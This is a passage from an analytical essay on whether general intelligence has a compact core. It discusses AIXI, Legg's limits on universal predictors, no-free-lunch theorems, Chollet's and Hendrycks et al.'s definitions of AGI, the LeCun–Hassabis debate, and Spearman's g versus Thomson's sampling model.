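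AIXI's generality also puts it at a disadvantage in any particular environment. It starts with no knowledge of roads or pedestrians, for example. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about the Earth will do better on it, and that nobody should want to be a passenger in a car that AIXI is driving. A passenger wouldn't care that Google's self-driving system would do much worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

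*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still treats universal AI of this kind as the endpoint of machine intelligence. An endpoint can help define what counts as a better machine, but it doesn't explain how to build one.

### A short program that is nearly as fast as the fastest

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) came closer to a usable core by addressing a narrower kind of problem. It describes one algorithm that solves any problem with an exact formal specification, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. On large enough inputs, the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, even if nobody knows that program beforehand.

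The algorithm does three jobs at once. It spends 10% of its time going through all mathematical proofs, looking for any that show a program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the given input. It spends the other 80% running whichever program has the shortest limit so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on. Because it starts again with twice as many steps each time, starting with a slow program wastes little time.

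Its running time on an input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the proven time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, and c and d are fixed numbers that don't depend on x. Mathematicians know ways of multiplying two n-by-n grids in about n^2.81 steps. If a provably correct method existed that took n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would find it and match it to within a factor of five on big enough grids, even if no human ever discovered it.

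The problem is the constant c, which doubles with every extra bit in the proof that the algorithm has to find. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, c is more than 10^300 steps. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than 10^36. Hutter called his constants "tremendous" and hoped that better proof-finding methods would shrink them.

Hutter also showed that the fastest program for a problem is among the shortest ones. His algorithm can take as its specification the shortest program that provably solves the problem, however slow that program is. The combined program is only a fixed number of instructions longer, and it is fast on large inputs. Speed on large inputs therefore doesn't require a long program, which supports the core view about as strongly as mathematics can.

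The support is limited, partly because most of what people call general intelligence deals with badly specified problems, such as being a good plumber, and Hutter wrote that his theorem doesn't help with those at all. The constant c also illustrates the value of prior knowledge, because each bit of the proof that someone already knows halves the search. Accumulated tools store the results of earlier searches, so an engineer who remembers the right method can skip a search that would outlast the universe.

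### Why a powerful predictor has to be long

AIXI bases its predictions on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. This method predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far and giving shorter programs more weight. It is elegant and very general, but no computer can carry it out exactly. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether an equally elegant and general method could run on a computer.

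In Legg's set-up, a predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each next symbol. It has learned the sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg proved that, even with unlimited time, memory and data, any predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n must itself have a description length of about n or more.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. A program runs the predictor, outputs the opposite of its first guess, feeds that symbol back to it, and repeats this forever. The sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, because the program consists of the predictor plus a few instructions. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the instructions take 50 bits, the sequence has a description of at most 1,050 bits. So any predictor that can learn every sequence with a description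 of up to 1,050 bits must be longer than 1,000 bits. Guessing at random doesn't help, since the program can always output whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor is then right at most half the time on average. Legg extended the result to agents that act for rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

This rules out a short program that can learn everything, but a long program need not be a collection of many tools. Legg also showed how to build a predictor barely longer than his theorem requires, using a short routine and one very large number. The number is how many programs of up to n bits produce output forever. The routine runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many have produced enough symbols, then copies one that matches the sequence so far. Nearly all the predictor's length is in the number, which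 no short program can compute. The number contains no knowledge of plumbing, chess or anything else people would call a skill.

Legg's hardest sequences are also extremely slow to compute. He showed that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, at least from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to reach. That allows about 10^30 steps for the hundredth symbol, so it probably covers nearly everything anyone will ever need to predict. But the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which could take about 10^60 steps by the hundredth symbol, so it is useless in practice.

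A fast predictor can't learn the same range of sequences. Legg noted that his argument still works if complexity includes running time, because outputting the opposite of the predictor's guess takes almost no extra time. So for any fast predictor, there is a sequence it can't learn that takes hardly any longer to produce than the predictor takes to guess. How much this matters depends on how often the world behaves like that sequence. Physical processes like weather don't adapt to defeat a predictor, though a good poker player might.

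Legg also showed that past some level of generality, which he put in the order of 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a particular predictor is that general, even if it is. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the first theorem. Legg concluded that at some point the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental. That should worry anyone who hopes to derive the core of intelligence from theory alone, although the result only limits proofs that a predictor can learn every sequence up to some length. It might still be possible to prove that a predictor works well on the kinds of data people care about.

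### Short on which machine?

All these description lengths depend on the reference machine. Any such machine can run programs written for another if someone adds a translator, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that, for Solomonoff's kind of prediction, changing machines therefore changes the number of mistakes only by a constant, however long the sequence. But the constant can matter a lot when descriptions are short. In the toy case, another machine might describe the three environments in 10, 5 and 2 bits instead of 2, 5 and 10. The agent that scored 0.25 would then score about 0.001, and the agent that scored 0.03 would score about 0.28.

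Legg and Hutter noticed this in 2007, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Later work by Leike and Hutter undermined that expectation. They constructed a machine on which AIXI starts with a strong belief that the world will behave normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but will never give another reward if the agent departs from it. AIXI follows the routine, so it never sees evidence that the belief is wrong. It will depart from the routine only if the routine's expected reward falls almost to zero. If the routine guesses one symbol in three correctly in a prediction game, so will AIXI, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

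Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score almost as low as possible if its machine is badly chosen, and that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on some machine. These results removed most of the mathematical guarantees that had made AIXI look like the best agent in an absolute sense. Laurent Orseau had already shown in 2010 that AIXI doesn't learn to act well in every environment a computer could simulate.

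These machines are contrived, but a simple rule may not exclude them. If AIXI sticks to the routine as long as it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, a translator of about ten bits can run an ordinary machine's programs on the rigged one. Describing the rigged machine takes little more than describing an ordinary machine and the routine. Leike and Hutter called such machines unnatural but reported that nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

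More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to the probability it assigns to each, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter pointed out that one exploring agent would have to try actions it knew were very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

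The choice of machine can put unacknowledged content into the agent. If our world has a short description on some machine, an agent built on that machine has a head start there. So anyone who claims that the core of intelligence is short should say which language the description is in and how much about our world is built into that language.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

A different set of theorems seems to rule out general learners. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner does equally well on unseen examples when its performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. Imagine a program that has to sort 100 mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and has seen the correct answers for 99 of them. Two sets of answers fit what it has seen, one in which the last mushroom is edible and one in which it is poisonous. If both are equally likely, any guess about that mushroom has a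 50% chance of being right, and the first 99 answers don't help.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use this theorem to argue against definitions of general intelligence that cover every computable task, and they label Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible". They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better at those.

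Legg and Hutter had answered the first argument in 2007. The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely, whereas their measure gives simple environments more weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that if every set of answers is equally likely, past examples carry no information about new ones, so learning is impossible whichever learner is chosen.

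Nearly all possible data are noise that no program can compress much. Fewer than one string in 10^29 has a description even 100 bits shorter than itself. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real data are very different. They used trained neural networks to compress the correct labels in collections of images and tables, usually to a far smaller size than random labels would allow. They also rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of pictures and gave them to networks designed for image recognition. The networks still favoured the true labels over random ones, and the researchers could prove limits on their error rates on new data. Language models also favoured simple number sequences, even before training.

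This is good evidence that one kind of learner can work in seemingly unrelated subjects, because simple patterns are common in all of them. It is weaker evidence that the general learner is as good as a specialist. A network built for pictures can learn something about flight delays and still do worse than a method designed for tables. The energy argument of Goldfeder and colleagues therefore holds in a weaker form. A system of fixed size that covers many tasks has less room for the details of each, but if the tasks share a lot of structure, what it learns once will help with many of them and the loss could be small.

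### What a compact core could be

People who say intelligence has a compact core may mean that it has a short specification. AIXI is an example, if one accepts Legg and Hutter's definition and their choice of weights. But short specifications are common, and they give almost no information about how hard something is to build. For example, "Find the shortest route through these sixty towns" is a short specification, and there are nearly 10^80 routes to compare.

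They may instead mean a short program that runs efficiently. Byrnes needs something like this, since he expects the undiscovered core to use far less computing power than today's AI, and description length doesn't measure computing power. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a measure that counts running time as well as length, partly because a tiny program that runs for an enormous time isn't simple in any useful sense. The short, general programs in these proofs all stay short by relying on a search whose computation grows exponentially. A much more efficient short program could exist for the small part of all possible problems that our world contains. Legg's theorem doesn't rule this out, because nobody needs to learn every sequence, but none of these results shows that such a program exists.

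The remaining possibility is a short learner that becomes capable by absorbing a great deal of data. Goldblum and colleagues' results fit this possibility best, and it is compatible with Legg's theorem. Legg's predictors already had unlimited access to the sequence they were predicting, so more of the same data wouldn't help them, but information from elsewhere can. If a 100-kilobyte training program learns from ten terabytes of text, a hundred million times its own length, the finished system may be a very long program by Legg's standard, because recreating it from scratch would require the text as well as the training program.

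Whether the 100 kilobytes count as the core depends on whether intelligence means the learning or the finished skill. François Chollet's definition, which rates how efficiently a system acquires new skills, would attribute intelligence to the learner. On the core view, a better learner might reach the same ability with a hundredth of the text, and perhaps go well beyond it, whereas on the toolbox view it would soon run out of things to learn from.

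## Do definitions based on learning or on lists of abilities describe one thing?

In people, the ability to learn and the finished skill usually go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it and could probably learn other things too. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this reasoning fails for machines, because developers can give a machine as much skill as they like, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by training it on unlimited data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its release.

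Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. Slightly simplified, a system's score for one task is

value × skill × D / (P + E)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much the people doing the measuring care about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. P stands for priors (what the system has at the start), E for experience, and D for generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond the training examples. Chollet expresses P, E and D in terms of description length.

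Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long. If the system's starting state already supplies 200 of those bits, P is 0.2. If training supplies the other 800, E is 0.8. A slow learner that absorbs nothing until its second pass through the training material has an E of 1.6, because Chollet counts relevant information each time it appears until the system has absorbed it.

Chollet illustrates D with points on a line. In training, the system learns that the answer is "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The test point is −0.1, where the correct answer is "true". The shortest rule that fits the training examples is "true above zero", which gets the test wrong. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. D is the share of the program that passes the test that is still missing, given the shortest training rule and the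 system's starting state. Chollet acknowledges that this seems to go against Occam's razor, but argues that preparing for an uncertain future takes information that the simplest rule for the past leaves out.

If D is 0.6 in the 1,000-bit task, and value and skill are both 1, the first system scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. The slow learner scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.6), or about 0.33. Suppose a third system's developers have built in 900 of the 1,000 bits. It needs only 100 more, so P + E is still 1, but D can't be above 0.1 because so little was missing. Its score is at most 0.1, although it will master the task soonest. Built-in knowledge of a task therefore lowers a system's score in two ways, by raising P and by lowering D.

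Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because they depend on shortest programs. Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, and published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles for making such comparisons. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

### Chollet's answer to the two views

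Chollet's definition favours a common learning process but doesn't require one. Knowledge built in for one task lowers the score on that task and doesn't help with unrelated ones, so the most obvious way to score well on a wide range of tasks is to have one way of learning that works on all of them. But a thousand separate fast learners, each suited to its own family of tasks, could also score well. P, the measure of built-in knowledge, counts only information relevant to the task at hand, so the other 999 learners would hardly lower the score. The system would do badly only on a task that none of its learners suited.

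Chollet thought that the toolbox view and the blank-slate view of the mind were both probably wrong. He argued that people acquire most of their skills during their lives, but can do so only because they are born with useful assumptions. He took this to be the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem. He drew his list of these assumptions from Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology. It holds that humans are born with a basic grasp of small numbers and space, and that they expect objects to hold together and persist and some things to act on goals. Other primates share most of this knowledge. Chollet thought the set of inborn assumptions had to be small, because evolution can encode in genes only what stays true for a very long time.

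He distinguished this knowledge from assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that the world consists of parts within parts. He regarded those assumptions as intelligence itself, so a fair test should control for knowledge but not for them. He conceded that the boundary is a matter of judgement. The brain's navigation machinery could count as knowledge of space or as a specialised way of learning about it, and anyone who classes it as a way of learning will conclude that the core is larger and less uniform. Content and architecture are similarly hard to separate in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

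*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. Chollet would partly agree, since he wrote that a good benchmark needs evidence that its scores predict success at real tasks.

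*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency, and cites this as support for Chollet's approach. The finding does show that accuracy alone misses large differences between systems. But the survey compared costs, while Chollet's formula measures efficiency only in terms of information. He listed efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, and a system could be good at one kind of efficiency and poor at another.

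### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, started instead from the abilities a system already has. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistics on test scores. The theory arranges human abilities in layers, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

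Their score covers ten broad areas, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They divide each area's points among narrower abilities. For example, on-the-spot reasoning has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding other people's mental states, and 1 each for planning and adaptation.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
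| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests describe tasks rather than giving a fixed set of questions, so people grade systems by hand and may disagree. An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58. The project's website shows scores for the same two models.

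GPT-5 got no points for storing new memories, where a well-educated adult would get full marks. Of the other abilities on the list, adaptation is the closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence. The researchers test it by having the system infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and GPT-5 got no points for that either. It still scored 57 out of 100, without any of the 11 points for the abilities most directly about learning something new and keeping it.

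The total score is compatible with general intelligence being either one core mechanism or many tools. Ten unrelated programs, one for each area, could score 100 between them if another program sent each question to the right one. A single learner that had picked up all ten abilities would also score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the toolbox view when they describe human cognition as many distinct abilities. But they also write that these abilities depend heavily on one another. For example, hard mathematics needs on-the-spot reasoning, and following a film needs sight, hearing and working memory. If reasoning were the core, improving it would raise scores in several areas at once, but separate improvements to several tools would do the same.

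*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. But the paper adds up points for separate abilities, and by that method an engine without a fuel pump could score 90 out of 100 while producing no power. The paper acknowledges this problem and warns that a system with 90 points and none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. It recommends publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

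*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the two profiles, replacing the plain average with averages that use a range of exponents, so that strength in one area makes up less for weakness in another. With an exponent of 0.5, which means averaging the square roots of the area scores as fractions and squaring the result, GPT-5 falls from 57 to about 49 and GPT-4 from 27 to about 15. With the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten fractions, both models score zero because of the memory result. A formula that penalizes weak areas requires the abilities to work together, but it doesn't require them to share a mechanism.

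The number of areas is also partly a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities in the theory, including smell, touch and bodily movement, and explains that the AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones. The theory lists storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while the definition gives each 10 points. If those two were merged and the nine resulting areas weighted equally, GPT-5 would score about 61.

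The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* objects that the researchers don't let systems use external tools in tests such as the one for long-term memory. It argues that a zero for GPT-5 was therefore no surprise, and that a machine could be generally intelligent without scoring 100. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude workarounds like searching a database, or keeping everything in a very long prompt, because they argue that these "capability contortions" break down over days or weeks of work. They may be right about today's workarounds, but Minsky thought a capable mind had many ways around each weakness, and a forgetful person with a good notebook can hold down a job. The definition isn't neutral here, since it tests for the abilities that people have and doesn't accept every substitute that gets the same work done.

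### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two well-known AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. One was Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta. According to *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, he said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense. He said that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." As an example, he said people are bad at chess compared with machines because they have too little memory to explore the huge tree of possible moves well.

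Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that, in principle, a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains are approximately such systems. He found it remarkable that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

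Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argued in their 2026 paper that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They wrote that even if brains could in principle compute anything, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel that their intelligence is general, on this view, because they can't see the problems they are missing.

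Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is too strong, because Legg's theorem rules out a single fixed program that can learn everything computable. A learner can overcome this limit if somebody teaches it a better method, but then part of the ability comes from the teacher. Being able to compute something is also different from being able to learn it. An old home computer with unlimited memory could run any program, including a brilliant one, but nobody would call the computer intelligent without that program.

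LeCun's chess argument is no better as evidence about a core, because it shows that human ability has limits, and a single mechanism can have limits too. Chollet made this point in 2019 by comparing minds with bodies. Human bodies evolved for the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they would not last long on Venus. They are general "only in a limited sense". Similarly, people find near-optimal short routes between a few towns quite easily but do much worse when asked for the longest route, even though the sums are the same. LeCun, Hassabis and Chollet would probably agree on most of these facts. The invention of the 747 most needs explaining, and like Yudkowsky's Moon landing, it is consistent with either one core mechanism or many accumulated tools.

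### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They don't define "useful", although the word determines which tasks beyond human ability count.

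They argue that a definition should be achievable, consistent and testable. They call the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because both use the word "general" for human-like abilities. This objection is mostly about wording, and their case for specialisation has more substance. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, when the tasks compete for space in the network or require conflicting changes to its settings. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made its large gains with training and design aimed at that one problem. They conclude that the same AI should not be used both to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

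Fast adaptation could still amount to a core mechanism, depending on where the speed comes from. A plumber with thirty years' experience might learn to fit a new kind of boiler in an afternoon, while a gifted beginner needs two weeks. The plumber is faster, but the beginner would probably score higher on Chollet's formula, because the plumber started with most of the answer. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is most similar to Chollet's, but their measure has nothing corresponding to P. A machine with a vast store of specific knowledge and mediocre learning ability could therefore do very well on it, as the toolbox view would predict.

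The range of tasks makes this harder to sustain. The authors write that the space of possible skills is effectively unbounded and that testing them one by one is hopeless. Nobody could prepare a machine in advance for tasks that nobody has listed, so it needs some way to handle unfamiliar ones. They suggest self-supervised learning and a world model. In self-supervised learning, a system learns what they call "generic knowledge" from unlabelled data by, for example, predicting hidden parts of it. A world model is an internal simulation that the system can use to plan, and they describe it as the hallmark of adapting to a task with few or no examples. A way of learning and a way of planning that help with nearly every task are very close to the few mechanisms that the core view proposes.

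They would object to this description. They reject any single architecture as "one paradigm to rule them all" and point out that the brain is a system of systems. They also argue that if there were one right architecture, AI would stop evolving once somebody discovered it. That doesn't follow, because one basic design can keep improving, as Hanson's locomotives did.

They also accept what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In their example, developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, though the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. On this account, the method for building specialized systems becomes more general while the systems themselves stay narrow. The learning method is then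 the core mechanism and the specialized systems are the tools, though this core is looser than the small, undiscovered one that Byrnes expects.

An experiment could test how far the common part goes. Researchers could improve a system's learning on one family of tasks, such as folding clothes, and see whether it then learned something very different, such as bookkeeping, faster. The core view predicts that it would, while the toolbox view predicts that the benefit would extend only to similar tasks, such as folding bed linen. Goldfeder and colleagues report no test of this kind.

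### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" when evaluating AI systems and measure only generality. They define it as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from some environment:

generality of M = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(t) is the model's performance on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q gives the probability of meeting each task. This requires no fixed list of important tasks, and no hidden trait that explains why a model does well. They object to both ideas, partly because models that rank higher on ARC don't always rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. That is weak evidence against a hidden trait, since voters may also like answers that are friendly or well laid out.

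They illustrate the proposal with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. Another assumes that a single quantity, "athletic intelligence", underlies all three sports, and fails because the sports require incompatible designs. The third aims for the best average performance and succeeds with a robot that has learned "a representation that transfers flexibly across all tasks". But a representation that helps with every sport is very close to the hidden trait that the second engineer was looking for. If the sports really had nothing in common, aiming for the best average would produce a compromise between three different machines.

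Their supporting theorem has a similar limit. Under it, learning from n tasks together, rather than one, tightens a bound on the gap between measured and true performance by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks make it about ten times tighter. This makes the estimate of average performance more reliable but doesn't show that performance is high, and how much one task helps with another depends on what they share.

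Dhar and colleagues recognise that two models can have equal averages even if one fails at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore add a second number, which is higher when a model's successes fall within a narrow band of difficulty. This number makes sense only alongside a measure of how much the model can do, because on its own it favours weak models. For example, if model A solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and model B solves every task up to difficulty 10, their formula makes A about 32 times as general as B.

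Some people think present models are already general. Goldfeder and colleagues cite two articles claiming that AGI has arrived, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig in 2023 and by Eddy Chen and others in *Nature* in 2026, as signs of how confused the term has become. Hassabis's reply to LeCun can be used to argue for the more limited claim that models are general in principle. He described both the human brain and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. If a brain is general because of the range of things it could do in principle, he has no obvious reason to deny that a model that can also follow arbitrary instructions step by step is general.

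This is a fair argument about what the models could do, but it depends on their having enough time, memory and data, and Hendrycks and colleagues found the worst gap in memory. GPT-5 could work with an entire codebase included in its prompt, which is a kind of learning, but without outside help it kept none of that for the next conversation. On Chollet's definition, the intelligence belongs more to the training process that made such a model than to the model itself. Hassabis could answer that people also need notebooks, and that a model with a good enough external memory would meet his condition.

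## If abilities rise and fall together, must they share one cause?

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from a theory of the human mind that has a general factor, g, at the top. For many people, g is the strongest evidence that intelligence is one thing. The idea of g goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better on others, even if the tests have little in common. School marks follow the same pattern. The wiki entry *General intelligence* gives a correlation of 0.67 between students' scores in French and English. If the correlation were 1, a student's French score would determine their English score exactly, and if it were 0, the French score would be no help in predicting the English one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other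 predicts, about 45% here.

Spearman thought that a single general ability contributes to every test. A score also has a part that is specific to the subject, and some luck. With everything scaled to have the same spread, his theory is

score on test i = a_i × g + everything specific to test i

where a_i is the test's loading, meaning its correlation with g. The specific parts have nothing to do with one another, so two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is a_i × a_j. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would correlate at 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. Among people with the same g, the correlations should vanish.

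Spearman's own data nearly fit that bold prediction, but larger and more varied sets of tests did not. As a statistician recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), psychologists responded by adding smaller factors, such as one shared only by verbal tests, and kept the name g for the largest.

To extract a general factor, a researcher gives many people a set of tests, calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, and looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. For k tests that all correlate equally, at r, its share of the total variance (the spread in the scores) is

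(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first principal component explains 46% of the variance in ten tests that all correlate at 0.4, and 55% if they correlate at 0.5. It explains 10% even if the tests are unrelated, because each test supplies a tenth of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) gives the usual share in people as 40 to 60%. The 2007 essay gives a lower figure, usually around a third. Method probably accounts for part of the gap, since a principal component also includes a little of the variance specific to each test, which other kinds of factor analysis try to leave out.

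### How much of g is arithmetic?

If every pair of tests correlates positively, the leading factor must mathematically have a positive weight on every test. One statistician compared this with an analysis of ten facts about different models of car. The leading factor, which measured the car's size, rose with price, engine size, weight and horsepower and fell with fuel economy. That is a useful summary, but no single part of a car makes it big.

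The guarantee doesn't cover how large the leading factor is, so he tested that. He made tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests and extracted one factor from each. Over a thousand tables, the factor described 47% of the variance on average. In his first table it described 56%, which rose to 68% when he dropped the test that fitted worst. A test designer who discards questions that correlate poorly with the rest will get a similar improvement without learning anything about the mind.

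His simulation shows that a leading factor that accounts for half the variance is weak evidence for a single cause. He doesn't claim that it shows g is an illusion, and it doesn't, because real correlations are not random numbers, and researchers have found positive ones in many populations and with many sets of tests.

### Thomson's independent abilities

By 1914 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realised that a perfect general factor can appear even when no general ability exists (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities, or bonds, so being good at one does not predict being good at another. Each test draws on a random selection of these abilities, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on them.

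Suppose that test i uses a fraction p_i of the abilities, or N × p_i of them. If each ability has a variance of 1, the score has a variance of N × p_i. Test j makes its own random selection, so it will include a fraction p_j of the abilities that test i uses. The two tests therefore share about N × p_i × p_j abilities. Only the shared abilities make the two scores rise and fall together, so this number is also the covariance of the scores. Dividing it by the two spreads gives the correlation:

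N p_i p_j / √(N p_i × N p_j) = √(p_i × p_j) = √p_i × √p_j

In Spearman's theory, the correlation between tests i and j is a_i × a_j, where a_i and a_j are the tests' loadings on a single general factor. In Thomson's sampling theory, each test draws at random on many independent mental elements, and the expected correlation is √p_i × √p_j, where p_i and p_j are the proportions of those elements that the tests use. If the loadings are √p_i and √p_j, the two theories give the same correlation for every pair of tests.

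If there are 1,000 abilities and each test uses a random half of them (p = 0.5), any two tests share about 250 of their 500 abilities and correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. The overlap varies, but typically by only about eight abilities, so all the correlations are close to 0.5. A researcher who saw only the scores would find a single factor with a loading of about 0.71 on every test, and would conclude that g accounts for half the variance of each, which is the middle of the usual human range. Tests can also use different fractions of the abilities. Those that use 81%, 49% and 25% correlate at 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35, the same correlations as in the example of Spearman's theory.

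In Thomson's model, the general factor still measures the total of a person's abilities. A test that uses half the abilities correlates with that total at √0.5, which is also its loading on the factor. Among people with equal totals, the tests no longer correlate. In the garage analogy, g is how well stocked the shelves are. The best-stocked garage will probably do better than the others on brakes, bodywork and electrics, so anyone who ranked garages on these jobs could extract a general factor. But the model has no core mechanism. If ten tests each used a random half of 1,000 abilities, only about one ability would take part in all ten.

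Krakauer summarises other evidence that supporters cite for g as a real cause. General factors from different sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95, and g predicts job performance, education and health. Thomson's model can produce similar agreement between sets of tests. If each test in two separate sets of twenty uses a random half of the abilities, the total scores on the two sets correlate at about 0.95. The model could also explain the link with job performance, since a person with many useful abilities should do well at work.

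Statisticians have since worked out how to fit Thomson's model to real scores. *Measuring mental capacity* compares it with Spearman's and calls the two "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different accounts of the brain. The note *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) looks for evidence other than correlations. If a few factors set everything except luck, people's average scores over many retests would have to fall into a restricted pattern. With one factor, for example, everyone with the same average in vocabulary would have the same average in arithmetic. With thousands of abilities, there would be no such restriction. But Spearman also allowed each test its own specific ability, which would scatter the averages in much the same way.

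Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson's model is not a serious rival to Spearman's because it restates the same ideas from a different starting point, and notes that Thomson refused to present it as an accurate description of how the mind physically works. This is fair about the mathematics but less convincing about the mind, because someone who wanted to raise g would look for one thing to improve under Spearman's theory but would have to improve hundreds under Thomson's.

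Thomson's sampling theory attributes correlations between mental tests to overlap in the mental components they use. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, thought the theory was probably wrong because evidence suggested that some abilities were anatomically or functionally independent. If two abilities share no machinery but people's scores on them still correlate, overlap can't explain the correlation. Such a correlation would also count against a single mechanism used for both abilities, but other kinds of causes would remain possible.

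### Causes other than a shared design

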